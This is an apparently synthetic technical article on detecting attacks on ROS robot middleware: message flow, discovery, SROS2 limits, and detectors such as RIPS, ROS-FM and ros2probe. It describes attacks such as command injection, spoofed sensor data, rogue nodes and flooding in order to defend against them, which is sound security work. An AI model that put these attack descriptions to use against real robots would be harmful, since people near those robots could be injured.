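# Detecting intrusions and anomalies in robot middleware traffic

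## How robot programs exchange messages and how attackers interfere

A mobile robot usually runs separate programs to read the laser scanner, estimate the robot's position, plan a route and drive the wheels. These programs exchange results through a shared layer of software called middleware. The most common choice is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system, usually Linux. An intrusion detection system for a robot monitors the messages in this layer and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. An intrusion prevention system also responds, for instance by stopping the robot.

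Conventional network security tools can monitor the cables and radio links that carry robot messages. But in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*, Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024) argue that these tools catch low-level network attacks without inspecting robot messages thoroughly, and that they have no robot-specific response such as switching off an arm. A command to drive at 0.8 metres per second is a valid packet, but it may be dangerous depending on which program sent it and where the robot is.

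ROS has two generations, ROS 1 and ROS 2. The maintainers voted to end support for Noetic, a ROS 1 release, on 31 May 2025. They reported in their announcement, *ROS Noetic End-of-Life*, that 80% of the community had already moved to ROS 2. Both generations matter here because much of the research on detecting attacks used ROS 1.

### One velocity command, from goal to wheels

A two-wheeled delivery robot might run ROS 2 and Nav2, an open-source navigation package. Each running program is a node. When an operator's program asks the robot to drive to a shelf, the request travels as an action, the ROS pattern for long jobs. The operator's program, called the client, sends a goal, receives feedback while the job runs and gets a result at the end. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes a navigator node that receives the goal and sends smaller goals to other nodes, including a planner, which computes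 a path across the map, and a controller, which works out how to follow it.

The controller produces a new velocity command 20 times a second by default, according to Nav2's *Controller Server* page. Each command holds a forward speed, a turning rate and a timestamp. The developers added the timestamp fairly recently, and their announcement, *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2*, lists detecting stale commands on an overloaded link as one reason.

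The controller publishes the command on a topic, a named channel that any number of nodes may publish on or subscribe to. This topic is conventionally named `cmd_vel`. On many robots, a smoother subscribes to `cmd_vel`, limits the acceleration and publishes the result on a second topic, named `smoothed_cmd_vel` in the package's ROS Index entry.

The last node in the chain is the wheel controller. It reads the forward speed $v$ and the turning rate $\omega$, ignores everything else in the message and converts the pair into a rotation speed for each wheel. With wheels of radius $r$ set a distance $b$ apart, the usual model gives

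$$\phi_{left} = \frac{v - \omega b/2}{r}, \qquad \phi_{right} = \frac{v + \omega b/2}{r}.$$

For example, if a robot with the sample dimensions on the ROS Wiki ($r$ = 0.3 m, $b$ = 1.0 m) receives a command to move forward at 0.5 m/s and turn left at 0.5 rad/s, its left wheel turns at about 0.83 rad/s and its right wheel at 2.5 rad/s. The motor driver applies the current needed to reach those speeds.

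The wheel controller also sends information back by estimating the robot's movement from the wheels and publishing the estimate on a topic called `odom`, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *diff_drive_controller* page. Nav2's controller reads the robot's current speed from that topic before it computes the next command, so a false message on `odom` can change how the robot drives even if nobody tampers with `cmd_vel`.

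ROS has a third pattern, the service, in which a client sends one request and gets one reply. Nodes routinely offer services for reading and changing their own settings. An attacker who can call these services may be able to raise a speed limit without publishing on any topic in the chain.

The node graph records which nodes exist and which topics each one publishes or subscribes to. On a delivery robot with a fixed set of programs, it should change little from day to day, so it is useful to monitor.

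### How nodes find each other

In ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps the list of publishers and subscribers. The ROS documentation describes how they connect. The publisher and subscriber of `cmd_vel` each register their address with the master. The master sends the subscriber the current addresses of all publishers on that topic and updates it whenever the list changes. The subscriber then contacts each new publisher, agrees on a transport (normally TCP) and opens a direct connection. Messages never pass through the master, so a monitor that queries only the master can detect which programs have registered but not what they send.

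An attacker can easily exploit this procedure because a subscriber will generally connect to any new publisher on the list, and ROS 1 has no mechanism to check who sent the list. The attacker can register openly as a second publisher, or impersonate the master and send the subscriber a forged update, which leaves the master's records unchanged.

ROS 2 has no master. By default it uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial messaging standard. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides DDS discovery into two stages. First, each process periodically announces its presence by multicast, sending one packet addressed to every listener in the group. Processes that have found each other then exchange the topic names, data types and delivery settings of their publishers and subscribers, and connect wherever these are compatible. Each process builds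 its own picture of the graph. DDS treats nodes that share a process as a single participant, so a name in the node graph does not always correspond to a separate identity on the network.

By default, a ROS 2 node looks for all other nodes on every machine in the same subnet, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Improved Dynamic Discovery* tutorial. If the robot is unsecured, a laptop running ROS 2 on that subnet can join the graph without any exploit. Zenoh, an alternative to DDS that gained top-tier support in ROS 2 in 2025, turns multicast announcements off by default and spreads discovery information through routers instead. A monitor can therefore expect different discovery packets from Zenoh than from DDS.

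### What SROS2 protects

SROS2 is a set of tools that generate keys, certificates and permission files for the security functions of DDS. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, lists these functions, mainly authentication of participants, access control, and encryption and signing of messages. *SROS2* (2022) shows that the tools can secure a realistic robot by applying them to a small wheeled TurtleBot3 running Nav2. But according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page, the protection is off until the user switches it on, and even then a node with missing or faulty files starts without it unless the user also sets the strategy to "Enforce". A harder problem is that an attacker can take over a node that already has valid keys and permissions. If a software flaw lets an attacker take over the Nav2 controller, the node can still publish on `cmd_vel`, and the robot obeys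 its false commands because they are encrypted, correctly authenticated and within policy. Access control partly contains the damage, since a hijacked camera node cannot publish velocity commands if its permissions leave them out. How much it contains depends on the enclave, the unit to which ROS 2 attaches a security policy. An enclave may cover one node or the entire graph, and an attacker inside a graph-wide enclave can control the whole robot.

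### The attacks and their traces

Soriano-Salvador and colleagues assume an adversary who can do up to three things: read and alter traffic on the robot's network, run code inside a legitimate node, and manipulate the robot's physical surroundings. These abilities make possible six kinds of attack that recur in research on detection.

**Injected commands** are messages of the correct type that an attacker publishes on a command topic. They work because ROS topics are anonymous, meaning that a subscriber can find out which publisher sent a message but generally does not check, as the ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page notes. The genuine commands keep arriving, so the attacker has to send commands faster. Suppose that the genuine publisher sends 20 commands a second, the attacker sends 200 at even intervals, and the wheel controller follows the latest command. A genuine command then stays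 in force for at most 5 of every 50 milliseconds, and the attacker steers at least 90% of the time. This raises the message rate from 20 to 220 a second, which is easy to detect.

Attackers can feed a robot **spoofed sensor data** by forging messages on the network or by deceiving the sensor itself. *ROS-Defender* (Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of the first kind, in which forged localisation messages moved a robot to another place. In the second kind, the attacker might dazzle a camera or move a beacon, and the sensor's own node then publishes the false reading as it normally would.

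A **rogue node** is a node that should not be in the system, or a legitimate one that an attacker now controls. It may inject messages or only receive them, for example by subscribing to the camera feed.

In a **man-in-the-middle** attack, the adversary sits between two nodes and changes messages on the way. ROS 1 offers almost no protection against this. *SROS* (White, Christensen and Quigley, 2016), an early proposal to secure the middleware, points out that ROS 1 sends all traffic in clear text and cannot verify that a payload arrived unaltered.

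**Flooding** overloads a node or the network until genuine messages arrive late or not at all. Rivera and colleagues observe that encryption and certificates do not prevent it. The harm depends on the robot. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, estimates that a 50-millisecond delay, imperceptible on a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged one miss a step on a staircase and fall.

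A **node crash** removes a component. By default, the ROS 2 wheel controller treats a command as stale after 0.5 seconds, according to the ros2_control documentation. At 20 commands a second, that equals ten missed commands, and a robot moving at a steady 1 m/s would travel half a metre before it began to brake.

The table lists the traces to expect from each attack on an otherwise steady robot.

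| Attack | Node graph | Timing | Packets | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands | Second publisher on the command topic | Higher rate, uneven gaps | New sender or connection | Speeds that do not fit the planned path |
| Spoofed sensor data, over the network | Second publisher on the sensor topic | Higher rate | New sender or connection | Readings that conflict with other sensors |
| Spoofed sensor data, at the sensor | None | Usually none | None | Readings that conflict with other sensors |
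| Rogue node that only listens | Unknown node or extra subscriber | Little or none | New discovery traffic | None |
| Man-in-the-middle | Often none | Slight extra delay | Changed route or hardware address; failed integrity checks if security is on | Altered values |
| Flooding | Sometimes an extra publisher | Late and missing messages | Sharp rise in volume | Often none |
| Node crash | Node disappears, sometimes after a delay | Topic falls silent | Missing heartbeats | None |

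The delay in the last row comes from how ROS 2 tracks which participants are present. A node that crashes cannot announce its departure as it would in a normal shutdown, so the other participants register the loss only when its lease (a time limit that regular heartbeats renew) runs out. The earlier sign of a crash is therefore often that messages stop arriving on the topic.

Soriano-Salvador and colleagues would use the graph and the message metadata to find compromised nodes, and the message content to find manipulation of the physical surroundings. The graph and metadata work for detecting a compromised node that steps outside its role, such as a subscriber that begins to publish. But if a hijacked controller keeps publishing on `cmd_vel` under its own name and 20 times a second, but with the wrong speeds, the attack can be detected only from the content.

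### Three kinds of detection

A signature rule describes a known attack and raises an alarm when traffic matches it. A simple rule in Rivera and colleagues' ROS 1 system triggers when the logs show that a node has shut down during operation. Signatures tend to be precise about the attacks they describe, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet.

In anomaly detection, the designer records normal operation and builds a statistical or learned model of it. The detector then flags traffic that departs too far from the model. Typical inputs are the publishing rate, the traffic volume and the age of messages. This method can catch new attacks, but it can also flag harmless but unusual conditions, such as a crowded corridor or a new map.

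With a specification check, someone writes down what the system is allowed to do, and any breach raises an alarm. For example, one rule in RIPS, the prototype by Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, detects messages on the topic `/videocorridor` that don't come from the corridor camera. The ROS 1 wheel controller has a built-in check of this kind, which the user can set to brake the robot whenever `cmd_vel` has more than one publisher. This would stop the plain form of command injection, but it would also stop the robot each time a technician connected a joystick that publishes on the same topic. The specification therefore needs revising whenever the robot's legitimate software changes.

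Authors do not use these labels consistently. Rivera and colleagues call their detector an anomaly detection system, but its published rules include fixed thresholds and a list of permitted nodes, which is a specification. What a detector compares the traffic with is a more reliable guide to its type than its name. All three kinds only recognise attacks, and stopping a message requires another component, such as a policy enforcer in the path between nodes.

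### Counting hits and errors

Researchers usually score a detector by dividing a recording into observations, such as single messages or one-second windows, labeling each as attack or normal, and comparing the labels with the detector's alarms. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 10,000 one-second windows, 100 of which contain an attack.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
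| **Normal** | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) |

Four measures come from this table:

- Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 288, or about 31%.
- Recall, the share of attack observations that the detector flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of normal observations that the detector wrongly flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
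- Accuracy, the share of all observations that the detector classifies correctly, is (TP + TN) / 10,000, or 97.9%.

Accuracy is the least informative of the four measures when attacks are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on this recording, better than the one in the table. The false positive rate can also be misleading. Normal windows outnumber attack windows 99 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of 2%, more than two thirds of the detector's alarms are false.

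None of these figures depends on the order of the observations. Suppose the 100 attack windows were ten attacks of ten seconds each. A recall of 90% could mean that the detector caught nine attacks from their first second and missed the tenth entirely, or that it caught all ten, each one second late. Two other measures distinguish these cases. Attack latency is the time from the start of an attack to its first correct detection, and sequence detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags at least once.

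## Choosing where the monitor listens

A velocity command from the Nav2 controller passes through several layers on its way to the wheel controller. The sending node calls a publish function in the ROS libraries, which pass the message to DDS. DDS converts it to bytes, encrypts it if security is on and passes it to the operating system's kernel. The kernel sends the bytes as packets, and the receiving computer runs the same steps in reverse. A monitor can subscribe to the messages as another node, capture packets on the network, or observe the traffic in the kernel or inside the ROS libraries. The choice determines which traces of an attack reach the detector and how much the monitoring slows the robot.

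### An ordinary node that subscribes

The easiest monitor to build is a ROS node that subscribes to the topics of interest. RIPS uses a Python node that reads the node graph every half second by default and, if any rule needs message content, subscribes to new topics as they appear.

A monitor that subscribes to topics receives fully decoded messages, so a rule can compare a speed with a limit. It can read encrypted traffic if the administrator gives it keys and read permissions, and DDS also sends it the messages that other nodes exchange through shared memory. However, the first version of RIPS covers only topics, not service calls or actions. The monitor also appears in the node graph like any other node, so an attacker can find it.

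The main drawback of subscribing to more topics is the added load. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues measured it on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot with an arm, while it ran a receptionist task from the RoboCup@Home competition. The application had more than 56 nodes and 213 topics, and RIPS ran on its own fast laptop. Subscribing to all 213 topics significantly degraded the network and the other nodes. The researchers then tried different subsets and measured how fast messages on a topic arrived. With some subsets, the topic came in at more than 9 messages a second and 120 MiB/s, and with others at fewer than 2 messages a second and 1 MiB/s. Subscribing to the depth camera's live point cloud alone was enough to slow the whole application.

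The dedicated laptop didn't prevent this because much of the load falls on the publishers and the network. A camera node may offer the same picture in several formats, but a normal application reads only one. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ros2probe* that the middleware sends nothing on a topic that has no subscriber. A monitor that subscribes to everything therefore starts streams that no other node uses.

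The load also delays detection. In one RIPS test, the median time from a malicious message to the robot's response was 0.155 seconds when the monitor read one topic, and 1.09 seconds when it read all but two. RIPS therefore lets the administrator list topics to monitor or ignore. The ROS log topic, `/rosout`, must be on the ignore list because monitoring it creates a feedback loop.

### Why one more subscriber uses bandwidth

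DDS normally sends messages by unicast, with a separate copy for each subscriber. If a publisher sends messages of size $s$ at rate $f$ to $n$ subscribers, Yu and colleagues give the bandwidth it uses as

$$B(n) = n \cdot s \cdot f, \qquad B(n+1) - B(n) = s \cdot f.$$

A monitor thus adds one full copy of the stream, however many subscribers there are already. Reliable delivery adds acknowledgements and retransmissions on top.

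An extra subscriber to `cmd_vel` adds little traffic, since the topic uses about 0.03 Mbit/s at 20 messages a second. A point cloud of 2.72 MB at the same rate uses about 435 Mbit/s. Yu and colleagues included both in a simulated driving workload of about 830 Mbit/s on a gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry about 940 Mbit/s in practice. Without an extra subscriber, the original subscriber lost no messages. It lost 38.5% when the standard ROS 2 rate-measuring tool subscribed to the large point cloud, which raised demand to about 1,270 Mbit/s, and 75.5% when a recorder subscribed to every topic.

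Wireless links reach this point much earlier. With reliable delivery over Wi-Fi, a depth-image stream of about 150 Mbit/s lost 1.8% of its messages without an observer and 41.8% once one subscribed. If a robot sends camera data to another computer over Wi-Fi, a carelessly placed monitor could do as much damage as a flooding attack.

Multicast avoids sending an extra copy of each message to the monitor, but streams that only the monitor reads still add overhead. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues require multicast for RIPS, mainly so that a publisher cannot send messages only to selected subscribers.

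Separate copies also mean that the monitor and the subscriber can lose different messages. Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of packets at random and compared a recorder's losses with the subscriber's. The totals were similar, at 11.1% and 9.2%, but the recorder missed only 9% of the messages that the subscriber missed. A detector that looks for gaps in `cmd_vel` would find gaps in its own copy, which may be weak evidence of what reached the wheels.

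### Capturing packets on the network

A packet capture tool such as Wireshark copies traffic without joining the ROS system, so it adds no subscriber and doesn't appear in the node graph. It records network addresses, discovery announcements and retransmissions, as well as non-ROS traffic such as port scans. One decoder works for all the main DDS products because they use the same packet format, Real-Time Publish-Subscribe (RTPS), but Zenoh uses a different format.

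A network switch normally forwards a unicast packet only towards its addressee, so a monitor on a separate computer needs a switch port that mirrors the others. It still misses messages between nodes on the same computer. A capture tool running on that computer can record these messages if they use the local network interface, but not if they use shared memory, because then they are never sent as packets. On a robot with a single computer, shared-memory messages could be most of the traffic. Discovery still uses packets when the data goes through shared memory, so the capture would show the topics and their publishers but not the messages.

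DDS can encrypt only the payload, the payload and the parts of a packet that describe each message, or the full data. Encrypting only the payload hides the speeds in a velocity command but leaves the sender's identifier and the sequence number readable. The stronger settings leave little more than addresses, sizes and times readable. Even then, a jump in the command rate might show up in the packet counts.

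Ordinary capture tools also don't recognize ROS topics. Yu and colleagues note that Wireshark decodes each packet separately, so it cannot assemble the node graph or track lost messages, and that its capture filter cannot change while it runs. It therefore has to record all traffic to follow topics as they appear and disappear. At 830 Mbit/s, an unfiltered recording would take up about 370 GB an hour.

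### ROS-FM: filtering and blocking in the kernel

Extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF) is a Linux feature that lets a program load small pieces of code into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that the code is safe, and this check limits the code's size and use of loops. A monitor can use eBPF to discard irrelevant packets early, so it doesn't spend time copying and decoding them.

Rivera, Iannillo and colleagues (2020), in *ROS-FM*, used eBPF to build a faster successor to ROS-Defender that works with both ROS 1 and ROS 2. When a packet arrives, one eBPF program runs at the eXpress Data Path (XDP), a point in the network driver ahead of the kernel's normal packet handling. This program looks up the packet's addresses and ports in a table of filtering rules and updates the counters for that stream. If the stream is new, the program passes the packet to a second eBPF program, which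 reads the ROS 1 or DDS data to identify the topic and tracks where each node is. An ordinary program outside the kernel handles the more complex processing and sets the rules that the kernel programs follow, so new rules take effect after a short delay.

ROS-FM includes a policy tool that can drop packets. The administrator writes one-line rules such as `Filter: TOPIC == "map" && NODE == "A"`, which permits node A to use the topic `map`. Once a topic or node has a rule, the tool blocks any of its traffic that the rules don't permit, while topics and nodes without rules stay open. Other commands limit traffic or send a copy elsewhere. The tool also records each node's network address and blocks messages sent under that node's name from a different address. This stops an attacker who impersonates the node from a laptop, but not one who has taken over the node itself.

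Rivera and colleagues tested the policy tool with two existing attack kits. The tool blocked four of the six ROS 1 attacks, including one that added a false publisher, and partly contained the other two, which targeted stored parameters. The ROS 2 kit's attacks were designed to exhaust the processor, memory, disk and network, and the tool stopped only the network attack. The ROS 2 tests did not include injected commands, so the evidence for blocking them comes from ROS 1.

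Monitoring overhead depends heavily on the size of the system. In ROS 1, ROS-FM added 660% to the processing work of a system with one publisher and one subscriber, 23% with ten such pairs and 1.6% with 80. The start-up overhead is largely fixed, so it adds proportionally less as the robot's own work grows. In ROS 2, the overhead ranged from 515% down to 15%, compared with 80% to 110% for the standard command-line tools. All nodes in the basic test shared one topic, a much simpler setup than the TIAGo's 213 topics.

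Encryption removes much of the benefit. Rivera and colleagues found that encryption didn't slow ROS-FM much but prevented it from applying any rule that depends on reading the packet.

### ros2probe: copying only the topics of interest

Yu and colleagues designed ros2probe for debugging, and it raises no alarms. It is still useful for security because it can supply a detector with the node graph, message rates and losses without adding a subscriber. It works as follows:

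1. It opens a special socket on every network interface, including the one for traffic within the computer. The socket can receive copies of packets and sends nothing.
2. An eBPF filter in the kernel checks whether each packet uses UDP, the transport that DDS normally runs on, and begins with the RTPS signature. It ignores the rest.
3. The filter always keeps discovery packets, which it recognises by reserved identifiers.
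4. For a data packet, it joins the 12-byte identifier of the participant to the 4-byte identifier of the publisher or subscriber. It keeps the packet only if the result is in a table of topics under observation.
5. Large messages arrive in several fragments, and only the first carries the RTPS header. When the filter accepts a first fragment, it notes the stream so that it can accept the others too.
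6. A program outside the kernel reassembles the messages. It builds the topic graph from the discovery packets and adds node names from a built-in ROS 2 topic, because DDS discovery has no concept of a node.
7. When a new publisher or subscriber joins an observed topic, the program adds its identifier to the kernel's table, and the filter follows it without a restart.

ros2probe measures rates and losses using only the sender, sequence number, size and arrival time. It avoids most of the processing by not decoding the payload. It can also record complete messages in the standard ROS 2 format, so a detector that needs the content could decode them separately.

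In tests with ROS 2 Humble and Fast DDS, running ros2probe kept the number of discovery messages within 0.5% of the number in a system without an observer. The background process behind the standard command-line tools raised the number from 52 to 134 with one participant and from 1,484 to 2,247 with five. On a Raspberry Pi 4B receiving 500 messages of 64 KiB a second, ros2probe used 3.7% of the processor's capacity and at most 3.9 MB of memory to measure the rate, while the standard tool used 26% and about 46 MB. In the driving workload where the standard tool caused a loss of 38.5%, ros2probe caused none. Under injected packet loss, its recording missed exactly the messages that the subscriber missed.

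ros2probe works on copies of packets, so it cannot block traffic, whereas ROS-FM can drop the original packet. Like other packet capture tools, ros2probe cannot see message data passed through shared memory, and it relies on unencrypted RTPS. It also does not yet support Zenoh.

### Probes and tracepoints in the ROS libraries

A monitor can avoid the problems of encryption and shared memory by recording the function calls that nodes make when they send or receive messages. eBPF can do this too. In *Trace-enabled Timing Model Synthesis for ROS2-based Autonomous Applications*, Abaza, Roy and colleagues (2023) attached 16 probes to functions in the ROS 2 and DDS libraries without recompiling them. One probe records a new node's name and process ID. Two others record the topic and timestamp of each message, one when a node writes it and the other when a node reads it. The write probe should work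 whichever transport DDS uses and whether or not DDS then encrypts the message.

Abaza and colleagues ran the probes on part of a self-parking car's software together with a synthetic application. The probes used 0.008 processor cores on average, or 0.3% of the load of the two applications, and produced 9 MB of data in a minute. The aim was to model timing, so the probes did not record message content. The researchers matched writes and reads by topic and timestamp to link the two ends of a message. A security monitor could use the same method to find commands that the wheel controller read but no local node wrote. Legitimate commands from the robot's other computers would also lack a match unless the monitor collected traces from those computers.

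The alternative is to build recording points, called tracepoints, into the libraries. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) added tracepoints to three layers of ROS 2. They record when a node creates a publisher or subscriber, when it sends or takes a message, and when a callback, the function that handles a message, starts and ends. Callback times are not available from packets, and timing-based detectors can use them as input.

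Tracing adds little delay to each message. Bédard and colleagues tested message sizes from 1 to 256 KiB at 100 to 2,000 messages a second, with every tracepoint on. The mean delay rose by 0.0033 milliseconds, which is negligible for a controller that sends a command every 50 milliseconds. Users normally analyse the traces afterwards, which is a harder problem for intrusion detection. Bédard and colleagues suggest that the underlying tracer's live mode could support online monitoring, but they did not test it. The Python client library has no tracepoints of its own, and the tracing does not record when a node removes a publisher.

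Neither tracepoints nor eBPF probes give independent evidence about a hijacked node. Tracepoints run inside the node's process, so an attacker who controls the process may be able to bypass them. eBPF probes fire only when the process calls the expected functions, and an attacker could send packets without calling them. A rogue laptop on the network has neither. Packet capture is better for these cases because the attacker's messages still have to cross the network to reach a node on another computer.

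### What has changed since 2018

Much of this tooling is new. In an early ROS 2 intrusion detection project, TARDEC, a US Army vehicle research centre, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set out to monitor every node and service on a robot and alert the operator to irregular behaviour. Gupta's project page, *ROS 2 IDS ("Intrusion" Detection System)*, also lists finding out what ROS 2 lacked as a main goal. The page's sections on progress, limitations and workarounds contain only the word "TODO".

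In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) drove a TurtleBot 2 along set paths, added disturbances such as jerky turns and controller disconnections, and looked for unusual message timing. The detector caught 70% of the anomalies, but the paper gives no false positive rate and the disturbances were not attacks, so this is little evidence of how well it would detect intrusions. The problems they had collecting data are more informative. A node that subscribed to all topics and wrote the messages to disk made the system hang and drop messages, much as RIPS later overloaded the TIAGo.

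Several of the missing pieces now exist:

- In 2018, the ROS recorder could not pick up topics that appeared after it started. Yu and colleagues started its ROS 2 successor, rosbag2, before the publisher and it recorded every topic in their workload.
- A Python node that only subscribed could not list the topics in the system. RIPS, also in Python, now reads nodes, topics, publishers and subscribers through standard ROS 2 functions.
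- Gupta and colleagues asked for better profiling tools. Besides ros2_tracing, *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) lists Autoware_Perf and CARET, which measure delays along chains of nodes. DDS suppliers have added their own tools, such as the Fast DDS Statistics Module and Cyclone DDS Insight, but these work with only one supplier's product and still add traffic or instrumentation.
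- They also wanted a safe mode that keeps basic functions running after a failure. RIPS uses an add-on called System Modes to restrict the robot during an attack.

Two other requests were for message types that reject values outside a range and for a way to restore a node to an earlier state. None of these monitoring tools provides either, so a detector still has to check whether a commanded speed is plausible.

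### Matching the vantage point to the robot

For the delivery robot, it is reasonable to start with a node that subscribes to `cmd_vel`, `odom` and a few other small topics, since these take little computation to read and their content matters most. If the traffic is unencrypted, a kernel filter can add the node graph and the timing of the large sensor streams. If the robot uses encryption or shared memory, probes in the libraries can supply the timing instead, and packet capture is still useful for detecting unknown machines on the network.

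| Vantage point | What it provides | Effect of encryption | Effect of shared memory | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing node | Decoded messages and the node graph | None, if the monitor has keys and permissions | None | An extra copy of each stream under unicast | Checking values on a few small topics |
| Packet capture | Addresses, discovery, sizes, timing and non-ROS traffic | Conceals content and sometimes topics | Message data missing, discovery still visible | Grows with total traffic | Finding unknown machines and investigating incidents |
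| eBPF packet filter | Packet data sorted by topic; ROS-FM can also block | Conceals content and sometimes topics | Message data missing, discovery still visible | ros2probe: 3.7% of a Raspberry Pi 4B at 500 messages a second; ROS-FM: 15% to 515% extra processing in ROS 2 | Unencrypted robots with large data streams or little computing power |
| eBPF probes on library functions | Node names, process numbers, topics and times of writes and reads | Little or none | Little or none | 0.3% of the application's load in one test | Linking messages to processes on the robot |
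| Tracepoints in the ROS libraries | Publishing, receiving and callback times | Little or none | Little or none | 0.0033 ms per message on average | Detailed timing, mostly after the event |

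## Writing rules that catch rogue nodes

A delivery robot runs much the same programs every day, with the same connections between them. An administrator can therefore list which nodes should exist and which topics each may use, and set a monitor to raise an alarm when the running system differs. This specification check on the node graph needs no recordings of attacks and, in its simplest form, no message content. It is suited to detecting attacks that change the graph, such as adding a second publisher of velocity commands or an unknown subscriber to the camera.

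The approach comes from debugging. *New Package* (Bihlmaier, 2014) announced Advanced ROS Network Introspection (ARNI), which compares measurements of computers, nodes and topics with reference values. If a value deviates, ARNI can run a countermeasure to fix the fault or bring the robot to a safe state. It needs an extra node on each computer but no changes to existing nodes. *Drums* (Monajjemi, Wawerla and Vaughan, 2014) presented a tool that traces ROS connections to the underlying processes and network channels and records their resource use over time. Drums also includes anomaly detection software but cannot act on an alarm, according to *Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024). Both tools date from the ROS 1 era and were built to find faults rather than attackers.

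### Recording the expected graph

The SROS2 tools can draft the reference with one command, which inspects the running graph and writes a policy listing each active node and the topics it publishes and subscribes to. According to *SROS2*, the administrator can make this recording on a controlled network with security off, or use temporary keys with only access control off. The second option also works in the field on an untrusted network. Either way, a rogue node present during the recording ends up in the policy, so someone has to review it.

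A snapshot covers a single instant and can easily miss a service call or an action request, so it is sensible to take snapshots during start-up, shutdown and each kind of task, as well as during normal driving. The draft policy still needs several rounds of correction. In each round, the administrator enables access control with the draft, runs the application, collects the "permission denied" errors and adds the permissions the robot legitimately needs. *SROS2* warns that such errors may be inevitable with an application as large as Nav2.

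Monitoring rules can be derived from the finished policy. They are more useful where permissions are broader than a node's job, because DDS should already refuse an unauthorised publisher if every node has its own narrow permissions. Permissions can be too broad when nodes share a process, for example, since those nodes always share an enclave, or when administrators use wildcards for names that change, as they sometimes do. A rule can also change what the robot does, whereas access control only refuses the connection.

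### How RIPS evaluates a rule

RIPS consists of two programs on the same computer. The monitor is the Python node that reads the graph and any messages the rules need. The engine, written in Go, evaluates the rules. When the graph changes, the monitor sends the engine the current alert level and a description of the whole graph, with every node, topic, publisher and subscriber. It sends a separate event for each message it receives.

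A rule file starts with a list of alert levels in order of severity. One of the example files by Soriano-Salvador and colleagues has four: `__DEFAULT__`, `ALERT`, `COMPROMISED` and `HALT`. The level can normally only rise until a person lowers it. The exception is a level marked `soft`, which a rule may lower by one step. Each level corresponds to a System Mode, which determines what the robot may still do.

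This is the rule from their camera experiment, with shorter alert texts:

```
!topicsubscribercount("/coresense/image_raw", 0, 4) &&
CurrLevel == __DEFAULT__ ?
    trigger(COMPROMISED),
    alert("too many camera subscribers"),
    exec("/usr/bin/spd-say", "camera intrusion");
```

The part before the question mark is the condition. The function `topicsubscribercount` is true if the camera topic has between zero and four subscribers, and the exclamation mark reverses it. The second line requires the robot to still be at its normal level, so the rule does not fire again at every later change in the graph. If the camera has more than four subscribers and no alarm is active, RIPS raises the level to `COMPROMISED`, sends a text alert and plays a spoken warning through the robot's loudspeaker.

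With the commas, the engine runs each action whether the previous one succeeded or failed. Two other connectors make an action depend on the previous one's result. The order of the actions also matters. In one of the example files, a rule that halts the robot plays two spoken warnings and runs a five-second `sleep` command before it triggers `HALT`. If the engine waits for each command to finish, as the use of `sleep` suggests, the robot keeps moving for at least five seconds after detection. The rules in the experiments trigger the new level first, which is safer.

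RIPS has three kinds of rules:

- **Graph rules** use the list of nodes, topics and services, as in the camera example.
- **Message rules** run when a message arrives. They can check its topic and type, search its bytes for patterns with YARA, a malware-matching tool, or pass it to an external program that decodes it. That program could compare a commanded speed with a limit, for example.
- **External rules** respond to alerts from Snort, a conventional network intrusion detection system, or to a Unix signal that an administrator or another program sends.

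A rule's response can change the graph again. For instance, switching off the camera may remove a publisher, which produces a new graph event for other rules to evaluate. Because of this feedback, the developers made the language strict. The engine rejects a file that mixes data types, leaves a variable unused or calls a graph function in a message rule. These checks catch programming mistakes, but not an administrator's wrong setting, such as a limit of five subscribers instead of four.

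### Counting nodes or naming them

The camera rule counts subscribers without identifying them. If one of the four legitimate subscribers crashes and leaves the graph, a rogue node can take its place and the total is still four. An attacker who controls a computer on the robot could cause the crash. If the limit is above the normal number of subscribers, a rogue node can subscribe without breaking the rule even when none of the others has crashed.

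RIPS can also compare names. A rule for the delivery robot might protect the topic that its wheel controller follows:

```
!topicpublishers("/smoothed_cmd_vel", "velocity_smoother") &&
!topicpublishercount("/smoothed_cmd_vel", 0, 0) ?
    trigger(COMPROMISED),
    alert("unexpected source of velocity commands");
```

The first line is true unless the velocity smoother is the only publisher. The second line excludes a topic with no publishers, because otherwise the alarm would go off each time the robot started, before the smoother was running. A separate rule could detect if the smoother disappears during a task.

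| Form of rule | What it detects | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes, publishers or subscribers | An addition above the limit | A rogue node that replaces a legitimate one | A technician opens a debugging tool |
| Exact list of permitted names | Any other name and any absence | A rogue node under a permitted name | A listed node has not started yet |
| One forbidden name on a topic | That node outside its role | Every node that the rule does not name | The node gets a new, legitimate job |

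RIPS also has functions whose names end in `include`, but rule writers need to test which way each one makes its comparison before relying on it. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues describe `topicsinclude` as true when all current topics are on the given list, but in their navigation experiment, `topicsubscribersinclude` is true when the given node is among the current subscribers. A rule that lists permitted nodes but makes the comparison the wrong way round could miss a rogue node.

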